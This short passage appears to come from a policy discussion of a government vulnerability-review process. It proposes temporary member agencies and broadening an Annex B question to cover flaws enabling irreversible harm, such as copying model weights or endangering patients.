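Kenway and Garcia's idea of temporary members could help both groups. They criticized the PATCH Act for shutting out departments such as Agriculture and Transportation, which have only an occasional interest in software flaws. The secretariat could call in the health department for a flaw in medical devices and the labs' representative for one in AI servers. The question in Annex B could also be broadened to cover whether a flaw would let someone do irreversible harm, such as copying a model's weights or causing a patient's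 death.
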